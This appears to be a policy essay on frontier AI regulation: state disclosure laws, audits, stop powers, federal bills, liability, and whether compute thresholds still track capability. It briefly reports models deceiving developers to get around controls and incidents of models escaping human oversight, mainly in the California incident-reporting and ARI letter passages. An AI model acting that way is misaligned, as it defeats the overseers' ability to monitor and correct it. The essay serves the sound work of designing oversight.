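SB 53 is more than a disclosure law, because the state can fine developers that break their own frameworks. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that fails a certain test, releasing it anyway is a violation, even though no legislator chose the test. This enforcement is weakened by the company's power to rewrite its framework. The company has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could loosen a rule, release the model and publish its reasons afterwards.

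SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger a public release report. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes a similar duty in Illinois.

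The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline. In California, theft of a model's parameters counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer wouldn't have to report a stolen frontier model under that heading before anyone was hurt, when a warning would be most useful. The EU code classifies such a theft as a serious security breach and calls for an initial report within five days. California does require a report, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues list better incident information among what the state still has to secure.

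When legislators narrowed the California bill, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California legislative committee analysis. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the Act's fines apply only to large developers.

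New York has put more into administration. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. A levy on large developers will fund the office. These developers must also file disclosure statements, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should make it easy to spot any that have not.

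### How publishing something could change a deployment

The California and New York laws give regulators no power to halt a deployment, so a safety report can constrain a developer only if the developer cares how someone reacts to it.

In *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil (2007) compare eighteen disclosure policies and describe how disclosure changes company behavior through an "action cycle". A company publishes information, and people use it in decisions such as what to buy or where to work. The company notices the effects of those decisions and changes what it does. They argue that the policies that work are embedded in existing routines. The information reaches people when and where they are already making a choice, and their response shows up in something the company already watches, such as its sales.

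For an AI model, the chain has five links:

1. The developer publishes what it knows, such as the result of a safety test.
2. Somebody outside the company understands what the result means.
3. That person can do something about it that the developer would mind.
4. The developer expects this to happen.
5. The developer delays the release, adds a safeguard or drops the model.

Because of the fourth link, disclosure can work without any visible reaction. A developer who knows that a bank will ask about a failed test may fix the problem before publishing anything, in which case an outsider would see only a good report and a satisfied customer.

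The chain is also fragile, because every link has to hold. In the earlier example of 100 planned deployments, publishing a bad test result led to withdrawal half the time. That rate requires each of the four links after publication to hold about 84% of the time, given that the previous one held (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). If each held 60% of the time, publication would change only about 13% of the decisions.

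Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by releasing a model now instead of after another month of safety work. The extra month would turn a bad safety report into a good one. With a bad report, the developer would lose $400 million in contracts if customers reacted to it. The developer will wait only if it thinks the chance of that reaction is above 25%. Below that, a duty to publish the report doesn't change its decision, however detailed the report has to be.

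The penalty has to deter developers from withholding reports. In this example, a developer who expected customers to react would gain a great deal by withholding the report, and a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it. A public lawsuit from the state attorney general might, because customers would hear about that too. European law relies less on embarrassment and more on large fines. Under the AI Act, a company with $20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million.

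### Restaurant hygiene grades

The best-known success for disclosure is the restaurant grade card. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurant windows showing the letter grade from the latest health inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100. The county already inspected restaurants, but few diners had ever looked at the results.

Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) studied the effects of restaurant hygiene grade cards in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. After the cards appeared, inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't account for the whole improvement, so Jin and Leslie concluded that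 restaurants had become cleaner. The full action cycle took place, since customers acted on the grades and restaurants responded by improving their hygiene. Fung, Graham and Weil treat the grades as one of their clearest successes.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the health result with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that it was unsound. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness was likely to fall afterwards whatever restaurants did. The original study's method also showed an "effect" in other Southern California counties that hadn't changed their grading. Ho was later a senior adviser on the California report that recommends transparency for AI.

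The evidence that diners paid attention to the cards is stronger, because the reanalysis was about illness. The higher scores are harder to interpret. Some restaurants surely got cleaner, but an inspector who knows that a score of 89 will cost the owner money may also add a point. Ho had earlier reported severe grade inflation in San Diego, where nearly every restaurant got an A. The restaurant case therefore gives decent evidence that people react to simple information, but much weaker evidence that the public is safer as a result.

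Restaurants are also an unusually easy case for disclosure. A government inspector sets the grade, and the diner, who is the person who would get sick, can read it at a glance and may be able to eat next door instead. An AI developer writes its own safety report, which may be long and technical, and a business that has built its software around one model can't switch quickly. Most importantly, the buyer of a model wouldn't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims would mostly be people who had never used the model. Bommasani and colleagues concede that individuals can't opt out of effects on this scale.

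Customer pressure is a poor basis for the case for mandatory AI disclosure. It is more plausible for ordinary failures that harm the buyer, such as a model leaking a client's data. For catastrophic risks, legislators, courts, insurers, investors or the company's own employees would have to react to the disclosures.

### Who should receive the information

Public disclosure mainly serves the third link, since it reaches the most people who might act on the information. Bommasani and colleagues generally prefer it because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to spot harm, and governments have limited staff. Employees and courts can also hold a company to a published promise. But developers can redact whatever would reveal trade secrets or endanger security, and experts may need those passages most.

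Companies can tell a regulator things that would be unsafe to publish, such as how someone got past a safeguard. Confidentiality can also make people more willing to report their own mistakes. The California report gives the example of the confidential system for reporting aviation incidents that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. This kind of disclosure serves the second link if the regulator has experts who can interpret the reports, and the third if it has the power to act on them. Customers never see the information, so they can't use it to put pressure on the company. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but its annual report must be anonymised. An incident report might therefore lead to a new law in a year or two, but to no action on the model involved.

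Independent evaluators strengthen the first two links, because they can check whether a developer's account is true and explain what it means. They can also find things the developer missed. A law can only make a company disclose what it knows, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone can't fully understand the risks of a technology this new. Outside researchers need access to do this work, but some companies have had terms of service that let them ban people who look for safety flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a legal safe harbour for this kind of testing.

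Whistleblowers can also reveal what an official report leaves out. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports and monthly updates on what the company has done in response. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking and so might not protect an engineer who reports something dangerous but legal.

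Illinois has gone furthest towards independent checking. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must hand over unredacted versions of what it has published. The public will get a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report.

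An auditor with that access could catch a developer that had skipped a test it promised to run. But the audit mainly checks compliance, and the developer wrote much of the standard it is checked against. A company with an undemanding framework could follow it faithfully, pass the audit and release a dangerous model.

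## The case that neither is enough without power to check and stop

A third camp thinks the main gap in disclosure laws is that developers set their own safety standards, and that compute controls have a similar gap. Its argument runs as follows:

1. A compute rule limits who can build a model, but not what people use it for.
2. Disclosure tells people about a danger but doesn't remove it.
3. So unsafe deployment is limited only where someone can set a safety standard, check whether a system meets it, and impose a consequence if it doesn't.

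Even if compute rules and disclosure both fall short, official power to check and stop AI systems might be unnecessary, because customers or a company's own staff might keep unsafe ones out of use. Supporters of such power answer that these informal checks have already failed. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined Consumer Reports and other groups in a letter to Senate leaders. The groups cited a summer of incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight, and said that companies had not been fully open about them. They asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. Much of their complaint concerns voluntary transparency, though, so it is weaker evidence against mandatory disclosure laws.

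### How the other camps reply

Supporters of compute controls can reasonably answer the first premise by arguing that a hard cap on compute is itself a power to stop. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues sets a standard (10²⁴ FLOP), provides inspectors to check it, and bans any training run above it. That is everything the third camp asks for, and it takes effect before a dangerous model exists.

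The third camp can still object to using a FLOP count as the standard, since it is a rougher guide to danger than a safety test. But that is a disagreement about when to stop a developer, and both sides accept that somebody needs the power to do it. The first premise is more clearly true of compute thresholds and monitoring, which don't deny anyone compute, and of limits on new training runs when the dangerous model already exists.

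Supporters of disclosure can point out that it sometimes removes a danger, because a developer may fix a model to avoid an embarrassing report. California's law already lets the state fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, but it lacks an outside standard. A regulator with the power to block models would still need information from developers to use that power well.

A more basic objection is that the checking might not work. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that formal safety tests before release would be effective, because the risks are broad, models have many uses, and the technology changes fast. If the test in the earlier example of 100 deployments caught only 15% of the 20 unsafe systems instead of 70%, it would stop 3 of them along with 8 safe ones. Giving the regulator more power wouldn't help.

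### Stopping models without a published standard

Since June 2026 the United States has had something close to a power to stop AI deployment, but no public standard for using it. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of frontier models before release but expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict foreign access, on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

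Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. In August, senators asked which officials were responsible for decisions on release, access and continued deployment, according to *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime. ARI complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

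A government order to hold back a model constrains the company that receives it. But if the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government is holding back dangerous models or ones it dislikes. Developers also can't design a model to meet a standard they haven't seen, so the government's power deters them much less. The third camp holds that a limit needs a standard, a check and a consequence, and here the public can see only the consequence.

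### Regulating the use

Supporters of the third position disagree about what the standard should apply to. Frazier and Reddie would tie it to how people use a system. They compare Ford pickup trucks moving through a city at 10 mph with small Fiats driven by inexperienced teenagers at 90 mph. The Fiats are more dangerous even though the trucks are bigger and more powerful.

Their main technical reason is distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. A model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may do badly with records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. Further training can reduce the problem, but they argue that it can't fully correct the effects of the initial training. A clinic couldn't detect these problems from the amount of compute used to train the model.

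Frazier and Reddie want developers to disclose the subjects, sources and age of their training data, and how the model scores on measures of bias. An industry body could use this information to rate models for particular settings, much as the video game industry rates games for different age groups. If companies didn't set up such a body, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, could rate the models instead. Auditors would check that the ratings matched how the models were actually used. Frazier and Reddie would keep compute thresholds as a trigger for a closer look at a model's data and intended uses.

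This is a strong case for the first premise, at least for ordinary failures. But a rating is a form of disclosure, and neither version of the scheme lets the rating body withdraw a model. A clinic could ignore a poor rating. Ratings would also do little about deliberate misuse, since a warning that a model is unsuitable won't deter someone who wants its help to make a weapon.

### Koonin's three limits on regulating development

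Koonin accepts that governments can regulate the use of AI within their own borders. But he objects to rules meant to restrain the development of more capable models around the world, which he thinks face three limits.

Koonin argues that AI development is harder to verify than weapons development because it leaves no comparable trace. Nuclear weapons programmes need enrichment plants and rare materials that inspectors can look for. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but a laboratory may order suspicious DNA sequences or run large trials. AI development, according to Koonin, can be done from a bedroom by somebody with a credit card and a cloud account.

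This argument is overstated for frontier models because their data centres are hard to hide, although Koonin is right that a data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather. The argument is more convincing for smaller models.

National self-interest is the second limit. Koonin argues that countries keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice, citing the repeated failure of climate agreements to meet their targets. Limits on AI would be harder to sustain because a country that accepted them might also fall behind militarily. Open societies would comply visibly, but nobody could check whether closed ones did.

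The third limit comes from AI's benefits. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons without losing anything their citizens used, but giving up better AI could mean slower drug development, worse cancer diagnosis and lower crop yields. Doctors and farmers would therefore join software companies in opposing restrictions, and Koonin thinks no government could resist that pressure for long.

He still recommends domestic transparency rules. Frontier developers would have to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, which a government body could inspect in confidence. He prefers this to approval before release, but he sees merit in giving the government a modest power over deployment by letting it require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis. He warns that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater", in which companies produce paperwork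 that doesn't make anyone safer.

Koonin also doubts that supervision modelled on bank examination would give regulators enough leverage over AI companies, because the companies could move abroad or publish their models. But moving abroad would help a company escape rules on development more than rules on use, since an American regulator could still forbid American hospitals to use a model wherever its developer was based. His three limits are therefore mostly objections to global restraint on new models, and are compatible with a power to stop domestic deployment.

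### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules should target the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, rather than models or uses. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the past year, or plans to do so this year.

Rules that apply to individual models can miss dangers that come from the rest of the company. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It could also run dozens of small models together, each below any compute threshold. Regulators would also have to keep deciding what counts as a new model, because developers constantly modify and combine old ones. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities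 it had found, whichever model they appeared in.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give HB 1709 as an example of a bad rule on use. The Texas bill would have required impact assessments for AI that affected decisions such as hiring. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advert. Rules on use also place the duty on the wrong people when the danger arises in training, because a customer has little chance of detecting that a model is inclined to deceive its users.

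A company might try to escape a law for the biggest spenders by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating linked companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. Their approach works less well for models that are far behind the frontier but still dangerous. If many small groups could build models capable of helping with a biological weapon, the law would not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

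Entity-based regulation identifies whom to regulate but leaves open what the law should require, including whether anyone should be able to stop the regulated entities. The duties could be as light as periodic disclosure or as heavy as those on nuclear power plants, which need operating licences and face continuous inspection.

California has partly moved in this direction, since SB 53 and SB 27 both combine a compute threshold with a financial one.

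### ARI's standards, assurance and transparency

ARI's blueprint is the fullest statement of the third position. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its rules on standards and checking would apply to internal as well as public use.

Each developer would still write its own safety framework, but a federal regulator would set the minimum. The framework would have to cover five areas of risk:

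- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- models acting outside human control

The regulator would update the minimum on a fixed cycle, and the level of safety it required could never fall.

ARI separates two kinds of assurance, or independent checking. Compliance assurance means checking whether a company follows its framework. Adequacy assurance means checking whether the framework is good enough, which an audit against the company's own rules mostly doesn't cover. Private firms might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

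Federal evaluators would test the models, and a separate team would examine each company's practices. ARI wants both because they detect different failures. A test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an examination can show that the company never ran the test.

Companies would also have to report every quarter on how far AI was automating their own research, and report any major change within four business days of learning of it. These reports would be confidential, except for summaries of some safety information.

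There would be two ways to stop a model. The ordinary way would be through the framework, which would have to state when the company must halt development or deployment. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, work would stop until they settled it.

The other is an emergency order. A senior official could halt development, internal use or release, or recall a model from service. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This requirement protects companies from arbitrary orders but also narrows the power. A regulator with a worrying test result and no sign of imminent harm would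 have to rely on the ordinary rules.

A recall also works only if the developer can switch the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep that ability, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Neither a recall order nor a kill switch would reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

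### Liability as a backstop

Another version relies on courts to hold developers liable. A developer that has to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to make the model safe even where no regulation requires it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general seek damages from developers that caused catastrophic harm by failing to take reasonable care. The state bills that followed in 2025 left out that kind of liability and focused on transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

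Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model now instead of fixing a flaw first. The flaw has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $2 billion, and a developer that had to pay in full would wait. But the developer can't pay more than it owns. Its expected cost is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, so releasing the model now is still profitable. If victims had only a 50% chance of proving that the model caused the harm, the expected cost would fall to $100 million.

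Liability can work well for smaller harms, and it can also give other rules more force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses another federal blueprint, argues that liability for severe harms is what would give a developer's other obligations consequences. Turning that principle into a standard that courts can apply is hard. ARI would keep existing liability alongside its own scheme, and a company that passed a government examination could still be sued.

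### What each version assumes

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), for comparing proposals like these. The analyst first identifies why a proposal would govern AI, what it would govern, who would do it and how. The analyst then looks for the conditions that would have to be true for the plan to work, such as that the people it names can do the job and that its tools would achieve the goal.

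They applied this to five proposals from 2023 and 2024, including SB 1047 and OpenAI's approach to frontier risk. All five assumed that disclosures from AI companies were useful. Four assumed that the government had enough skilled staff for technical work such as setting standards, and four assumed that there were outside auditors able to examine AI systems. Narayanan and colleagues question the last two assumptions. Governments struggle to attract technical staff, and auditors may lack independence or clear standards to audit against.

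Applying the same questions to the versions above gives this comparison:

| Version | Who could stop an unsafe system | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Frazier and Reddie | The rating body could not; users could decline to adopt it | Developers describe their data honestly and users heed the ratings |
| Koonin | A government body could require fixes | Companies keep honest records and stay in the country |
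| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Depends on the duties the legislature chooses | The main dangers come from a few companies that spend heavily |
| ARI | A regulator, with court review of emergency orders | The government can hire enough examiners and write standards that track the danger |
| Liability | Courts, mostly after the harm | Victims can trace the harm and the company can pay for it |

ARI's version includes the strongest power to stop deployment, but it also requires the most from the government. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly says of the blueprint it reviewed that requiring models to pass an assessment before release constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new models.

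### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had before it three proposals that would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
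|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can stop a model | The government, by blocking it | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking release or ordering an emergency halt |
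| What a developer needs before release | No federal approval, and no binding federal safety standard to meet | Government approval | Government testing, and compliance with federal safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it in July. The first version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

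The proposals differ most when the regulator can't test every deployment in time. Suppose that in the example of 100 deployments, the regulator has time to run the original test on only 50, chosen at random. The other 50 would go ahead untested under a blocking power like the FRONTIER Act's, but would have to wait under licensing like the MONITOR Act's.

| | Power to block | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
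| Unsafe systems stopped or waiting | 7 | 17 |
| Safe systems stopped or waiting | 4 | 44 |
| Unsafe systems in use | 13 | 3 |

Too few staff can make a blocking power too weak and licensing too strict. In this case, licensing prevents far more unsafe deployment than a blocking power does, but mostly by delaying systems, and it holds up more than half of the safe ones. The regulator would come under heavy pressure to approve models without testing them properly. If it gave in, licensing would work much like a blocking power.

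Private verifiers could add capacity. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI policy organisation, supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act because he thinks competing verifiers, accountable for results, can adapt faster than fixed rules (Capitol Releases carries his statement). The Institute for Security and Technology counters that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be faster and more independent. Verifiers that depend on developers for their income also have a reason to be lenient. ARI proposes paying them through a fund the regulator controls and capping how much of their revenue could come from any one developer.

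Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as a targeted one for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

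CAISI could also hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. Compute is the most obvious input, so the proposal that goes furthest in checking and stopping models would also allow a form of compute control.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures wouldn't apply until July 2028.

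## Does training compute still identify dangerous models?

A regulator that can stop models still has to choose which ones to examine, and legislators have mostly based that choice on training compute, measured in FLOP. This measure is useful only if the models trained with the most compute are also the most likely to be dangerous, which was a fair assumption in 2023. But by the end of 2026, some of the most capable models had been trained with less compute than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American state laws, and better training methods keep reducing the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability.

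### Why a FLOP count seemed sound

Scaling laws gave the threshold its scientific basis. In a simple form, a model's prediction error is L = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ, where C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants estimated from experiments. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable error, aC⁻ᵇ, by about 11%. But the constants depend on the training method. Better data or a better algorithm lowers the error at every level of compute, so ranking two models by compute is reliable only if their developers used similar methods.

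For several years, models differed so much in training compute that differences in method hardly mattered. OpenAI used about a million times more pretraining compute for GPT-4 than for GPT-1, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and much of its progress came from scaling up roughly the same method. The research group Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability.

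Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) set out the early objections. A compute threshold depends on two links, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Both are looser than the direct, well-evidenced link between low birth weight and harm that lets doctors use a birth-weight threshold. Better data, fine-tuning and distillation can make a model more capable with little extra compute. How dangerous a capability is also depends on the safeguards and on where people use the model.

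Cohere's examples were weaker than its argument. It pointed out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But parameter count doesn't determine training compute, because a developer can use as much compute on a small model as on a large one by training it on far more text. Some of the small models that did well in Cohere's comparisons were also its own. Still, even Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, advised regulators to update them and combine them with other measures.

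### Frontier models below the threshold

The best evidence that the first link has weakened comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities.

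*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Outsiders had generally guessed higher, since developers keep these figures from their competitors. The article also reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on a 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

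The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. So a regulator who counted every stage of training would still have missed most of these models.

In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that took more than 10²⁶ to train. He reckons that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶, a developer using the newest methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. In that case, compute would still separate Anthropic's strongest models from the rest. A model can also be better at coding than any earlier model without being any better at helping someone make a weapon.

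In March 2025, according to Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The company said future models would be much bigger, but most of its 2026 releases were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a capability that requires C₀ units of compute today will require C₀/gᵗ after t years, and the requirement will fall tenfold every 1/log₁₀(g) years.

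Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated g from more than 200 evaluations of how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability and estimated g at about sixfold a year. The estimates may differ partly because the first paper covered only pretraining.

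The table applies these rates, and a faster one for comparison, to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. A developer training for 100 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip would currently need about 29,000 chips.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Chips needed after two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | about 3,600 | 27 months |
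| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 800 | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | about 290 | 12 months |

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would make up for about 15 months of progress. After another 15 months, a capability that once required 10²⁶ would require only 10²⁴, the level above which the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether.

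The calculation assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, which is probably wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 whose benefits grew with compute. The gains a leading company measures on its largest runs may therefore be greater than a small developer could achieve, and the erosion could slow as runs get smaller.

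Small developers would also have to learn the new methods, which leading companies have a strong incentive to keep secret. The immediate problem for a compute threshold is probably smaller models from companies that regulators already know about.

### Pretraining loss as a substitute

A regulator could instead try to measure what the compute produced. One such measure is pretraining loss, the average of −log p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls this measure by an equivalent name, log-perplexity, and proposes it as one that developers could share. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

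Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

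This looks like more evidence that algorithms have overtaken compute, although the loss curve alone can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of unused compute in quick succession. If that is right, much of the fall in loss came from compute. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

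Loss has also been a poor guide to capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on a broad index of capabilities began rising almost twice as fast during that period. In 2026 loss fell sharply, but capability measures did not speed up to match. METR's hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

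A company could also game a loss limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model which never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, so anyone who broke it or stole the research could advance very quickly. They still support the proposal as part of a broader set of limits.

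### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a pretrained model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train models to solve science problems and write code. It helps explain how OpenAI's models improved so much while their pretraining loss stayed the same.

Kaplan compares models with similar loss to show how much difference this stage can make. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Small gaps mean little because the tests behind the scores used different settings. The 12-point gap between the OpenAI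 models is harder to dismiss, especially since the model with the worse loss scored higher.

A limit on pretraining, whether measured in loss or FLOP, can therefore still let developers build much more capable models. Kaplan warns that such a limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. The case for counting only pretraining compute, which Heim and Koessler recommended, is much weaker than it was in 2024.

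The comparisons are not evidence against limits on total compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a method that gives long, log-linear improvement, which means roughly that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the amount of training by the same factor. A developer using such a method will eventually need a lot of compute, and a regulator who counts all of it will notice. But Anthropic's disclosure shows that in 2026 the total could still be less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

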